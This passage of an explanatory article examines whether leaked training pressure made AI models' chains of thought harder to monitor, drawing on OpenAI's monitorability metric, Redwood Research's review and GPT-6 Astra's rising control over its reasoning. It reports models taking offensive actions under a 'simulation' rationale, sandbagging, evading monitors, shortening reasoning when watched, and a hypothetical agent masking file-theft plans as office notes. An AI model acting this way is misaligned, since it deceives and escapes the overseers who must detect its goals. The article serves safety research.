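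Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have been a justification for the attack rather than the reason for it. The incident does not show what taught the model to reason this way. Training on simulated tasks could have made "this is a simulation" a habitual thought even if the chain of thought never leaked into the reward.

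### OpenAI's monitorability score

OpenAI assessed the GPT-5.4 models in two main ways. It compared the marks from graders with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant.

The score comes from OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. In its basic form, it is the product of two rates:

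score = (share of misbehaving episodes that the monitor flags) × (share of other episodes that it does not flag)

Suppose a model sabotages its work in 100 test episodes and behaves properly in another 200. A monitor reads the reasoning, correctly flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 20 of the 200. The score is 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. If training taught the model to leave out the revealing remarks in ten of those 80 episodes, the score would fall to 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63.

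Multiplying the rates prevents a useless monitor from scoring well. If only 1% of episodes contained sabotage, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time but would score 0. A monitor that flagged half of all episodes at random would score 0.25.

The paper applies this idea to several kinds of test. In some, the experimenters change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must recognise the change's effect on the answer. In others, the monitor must determine how the model solved the problem, or whether the model's output has some property, such as hidden sabotage. Redwood Research read the paper and had no major objections to the metric.

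A stable score is most informative if nothing else in training would have changed it. For example, if ordinary training would have raised the score from 0.72 to 0.76 and the leak lowered it by 0.04, OpenAI would see a constant score despite the damage from the leak. A second training run without the leak would help reveal that damage.

OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected. This is OpenAI's most direct test because it compares the model with another version of itself. But the test used only one retrained model, and Yan and Hewitt's results varied across random seeds, which suggests that chance could hide a modest effect.

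OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model for which Redwood reports the 1.5% rate. The evidence that its reasoning remained intact therefore depends more on the constant score and the grader comparison.

### The scale of OpenAI's smaller experiments

OpenAI ran follow-up experiments, nearly all of which put pressure on the reasoning in more samples than the leak affected in any released model. No amount of training in these experiments changed the reasoning properties that OpenAI measured.

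Counting affected episodes is more useful than comparing percentages. Other things being equal, an experiment that grades the reasoning in 100,000 episodes applies more pressure than a leak that affects 50,000 episodes of a much larger run.

The comparison also suggests that the leak may have affected fewer than the 15 million episodes estimated earlier from Redwood's guess about GPT-5.4 Thinking. If it had affected that many, nearly all of OpenAI's experiments would have needed more than 15 million graded samples. OpenAI may have run experiments that large, but a smaller leak is perhaps more likely.

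Redwood finds the experiments compelling for the kinds of change they measured, such as whether the model's reasoning became more confident. But OpenAI did not target rare remarks about worrying motives, which may respond differently to training.

### Redwood's verdict

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer judges that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern he would have had about deploying the models after learning of the leak. The 80% refers only to that added concern, so it doesn't imply a 20% chance of harm. For example, if the leak had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1% to 2%, removing 80% of the increase would bring it down to 1.2%.

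The evidence rules out a large and obvious effect, which seemed plausible before OpenAI ran its tests. It is much weaker evidence against a small effect on the grader that a very large training run could amplify. In the scenario described earlier, the grader penalises only mentions of power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes. The model could then learn to stop mentioning those goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

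Neither of OpenAI's main tests would detect such a change. The grader comparison could not detect a difference in one score out of 1,000, and the tests behind the monitorability score measure other behaviour. In the example with 300 test episodes, a remark that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would probably not appear, and the score would stay at 0.72 whether or not training had suppressed the remark.

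Redwood's error in multiplying 1.5% by 0.1%, noted earlier, matters here because Redwood argues that even such a small fraction of the run might exceed the training in almost any published experiment. If the run used ten trillion tokens, the correct fraction, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, would be 150 million tokens, while Redwood's printed figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ would give 1.5 billion.

At 10,000 tokens an episode, that is 15,000 penalised admissions, which could still be enough to suppress them. If the leak affected only 200,000 episodes, there would be 200 penalised admissions, and the argument would be considerably weaker. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the number of affected episodes.

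Redwood tentatively puts the chance that training suppressed remarks about power-seeking or other concerning topics at perhaps 3%. It adds that OpenAI may already know this didn't happen, if staff or automated monitors read enough training episodes to notice such remarks. Even then, they might have missed the loss of something less noticeable.

Redwood is less worried about a second possibility, that the grader might ignore the reasoning 99% of the time and otherwise change its score by one point out of ten. If that were enough to damage monitoring dangerously, Redwood thinks the monitorability score would probably have changed.

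### Suppressed remarks and harmful plans

A model that stopped mentioning bad goals in its chain of thought could still reveal a harmful plan there. Redwood distinguishes the alignment line of defence, which tries to determine whether a model has bad goals, from the control line, which tries to stop it causing harm even if it does. Suppressing a model's incidental remarks about its goals would mostly damage the alignment line.

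Suppose the spreadsheet agent wanted more access to company files than its task required. Before the leak, it might occasionally have written that more access would be useful in future, without acting on it. Training could easily remove that remark, because the agent does not need it to complete the spreadsheet. If the agent later tried to steal a password through a long series of steps, it would probably still have to write down some of the plan.

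Redwood says that without the earlier warning, researchers would miss evidence that the model was misaligned. It adds that the model might misbehave subtly in ways that need little reasoning, and that later models that learn from its outputs might acquire the problem. Redwood still considers the GPT-5.4 models too weak for their misalignment to pose a direct catastrophic risk.

### Rival explanations for less open reasoning

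If an affected model reasons less openly, the leak is only one possible cause. Redwood thinks habits inherited from earlier models and spillover from training on outputs could each have affected GPT-5.4's monitorability more than the leak did.

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, similarly guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, which he thinks has in effect optimised against the chain of thought, but he does not consider the accidental leaks the main cause.

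His leading explanation is that Claude sometimes does its thinking in the output, which graders are supposed to see. He also suspects that the example transcripts used to prepare a model for reinforcement learning contribute. Some may show a model that has clearly worked something out without writing down its working. A new model that imitates them could learn to leave out its working more generally.

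The leakage figures give Greenblatt's view some support. Anthropic estimates that leakage affected only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes, so if that model already reasoned much less openly than OpenAI's models, something besides leakage probably contributed. But even a low rate could have a strong effect, especially if the affected episodes came late in training. Greenblatt presents his view as a guess and has no experiment that separates the causes.

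Growing capability could also explain the rise on SHADE-Arena. A more capable model can do more without writing it down, and may also be better at following an instruction to keep something secret. Anthropic considered the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview larger than those between earlier releases, so the rise coincided with an unusually large gain in capability as well as a higher leakage rate.

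### GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability declined sharply in a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI disclosed no leak. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that it is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there.

OpenAI measures controllability by telling a model to follow a rule in its reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word, and checking whether it complies. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong commentary, quotes the results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

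| Model | Share of chains of thought successfully controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase in control makes evasion easier, but a model also has to use that control. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could lead it to shorten the text disproportionately, according to a system card passage in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The LessWrong commentary reports that this happened when Astra was attempting something bad.

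When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly underperform on a test, the model could evade even monitors designed to catch this. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

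Astra seems unable to hide reasoning that it needs. OpenAI gave it a secret mathematics problem alongside its main task. Astra could solve the problem, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions, looking for irrelevant mathematics, always detected the work. OpenAI also found no evidence of steganography, here meaning the concealment of reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

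*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that a model can use written reasoning to help with a harmful task without writing anything incriminating. The spreadsheet agent, for example, could list which folders it can open and when backups run. Those notes might help it steal files later but would look normal in an office task. Finding no hidden code in the reasoning would not rule this out.

### The unexplained part of Astra's decline

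OpenAI has not established why Astra became harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak, a member of its technical staff, has written that OpenAI believes the change was caused by a jump in intelligence, not by direct pressure on the reasoning or a change in the model's architecture. In another comment, reported by The Stack, he said that OpenAI would keep investigating the cause of the decline and trying to reverse it.

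*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* attributes much of the fall to capability but doubts that capability explains all of it. The fall was larger than earlier trends suggested, and the paper's author knows of nobody who predicted it. OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, but Astra's control increased during training. If both results are right, something about the training or the model probably changed.

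One possible cause is recurrent depth, a design that runs information through some of a network's layers repeatedly before the model writes its next token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) explains that this leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. Recurrent depth weakens the working-memory argument for monitoring, since the model can take more steps without writing anything down. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited Astra's use of the technique, and OpenAI believes it has done little damage to monitorability so far.

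Some independent evidence suggests that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well models solve mathematics problems with no chain of thought. According to the LessWrong commentary, Astra's result corresponds to problems that take people about 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine minutes expected from the trend. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. It also could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent.

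The decline was concentrated in tests involving destructive actions, SHADE-Arena and health questions. According to the commentary, this suggests that Astra writes less where its thoughts could count against it. Pressure on reasoning would produce that pattern. Such pressure could come from spillover, training data that discusses how developers monitor models, or a leak that OpenAI has not found. But a more capable model could produce the same pattern if it needed less written reasoning for those tasks.

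OpenAI's safety overview gives no leakage rate for Astra. If Astra had no leak, it is a reason for caution about attributing any fall in Mythos Preview's monitorability to leakage. A model can become much harder to monitor without leakage, so a fall in monitorability from one release to the next is weak evidence that a leak caused it.

### A comparison between task areas

Mythos Preview allows a better comparison because its leak was confined to computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering environments. If the leak made the model reason less openly, the change might be larger in those areas than in others, such as programming. Comparing areas within one model would avoid much of the confounding from other differences between newer and older models.

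In this invented example, the test is whether the model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. Office and programming tasks may prompt different amounts of reasoning even without a leak, so Anthropic would also need results from an earlier model without the error.

| Model | Office tasks | Programming tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model without the error | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
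| Mythos Preview | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

Mythos Preview mentions hints less often in both areas. The five-point fall in programming could come from greater capability or other general changes in training. The fall in office tasks is 15 points, so the leak could account for the additional ten.

Anthropic would need a fairly large test. With 100 questions for each combination of model and area, chance alone would typically move that ten-point result by about ten points, compared with about three points with 1,000 questions.

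The comparison could also be misleading. If Mythos Preview learned a habit from leaked office tasks and applied it to programming, subtracting the change in programming would remove some of the leak's effect. If its capability had improved more in office work than in programming, that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the leak. Anthropic could reduce the second problem by comparing environments that leaked with similar ones in the same area that did not.

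A reader of Redwood's post about Anthropic asked in a comment whether the model's control over its reasoning differed between software engineering and the three affected areas. Neither that post nor Redwood's later review of OpenAI's evidence makes this comparison. Outsiders would struggle to make it, because Anthropic released Mythos Preview to only a few customers and shows users automatic summaries of its models' reasoning.

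Comparing models with different leakage rates would be a useful second check. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 1.4%, and its successor, Opus 4.8, had 0.27%. If Opus 4.8 reasoned more openly, growing capability would be a poor explanation for the difference. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports one such comparison. Mythos Preview, which has the highest published leakage rate, controls its reasoning better than the later Mythos 5.1 when both receive the evaluation's default prompt. This is consistent with an effect of leakage, but it is only one pair of models, and the leakage rates Anthropic gave in August don't include one for Mythos 5.1.
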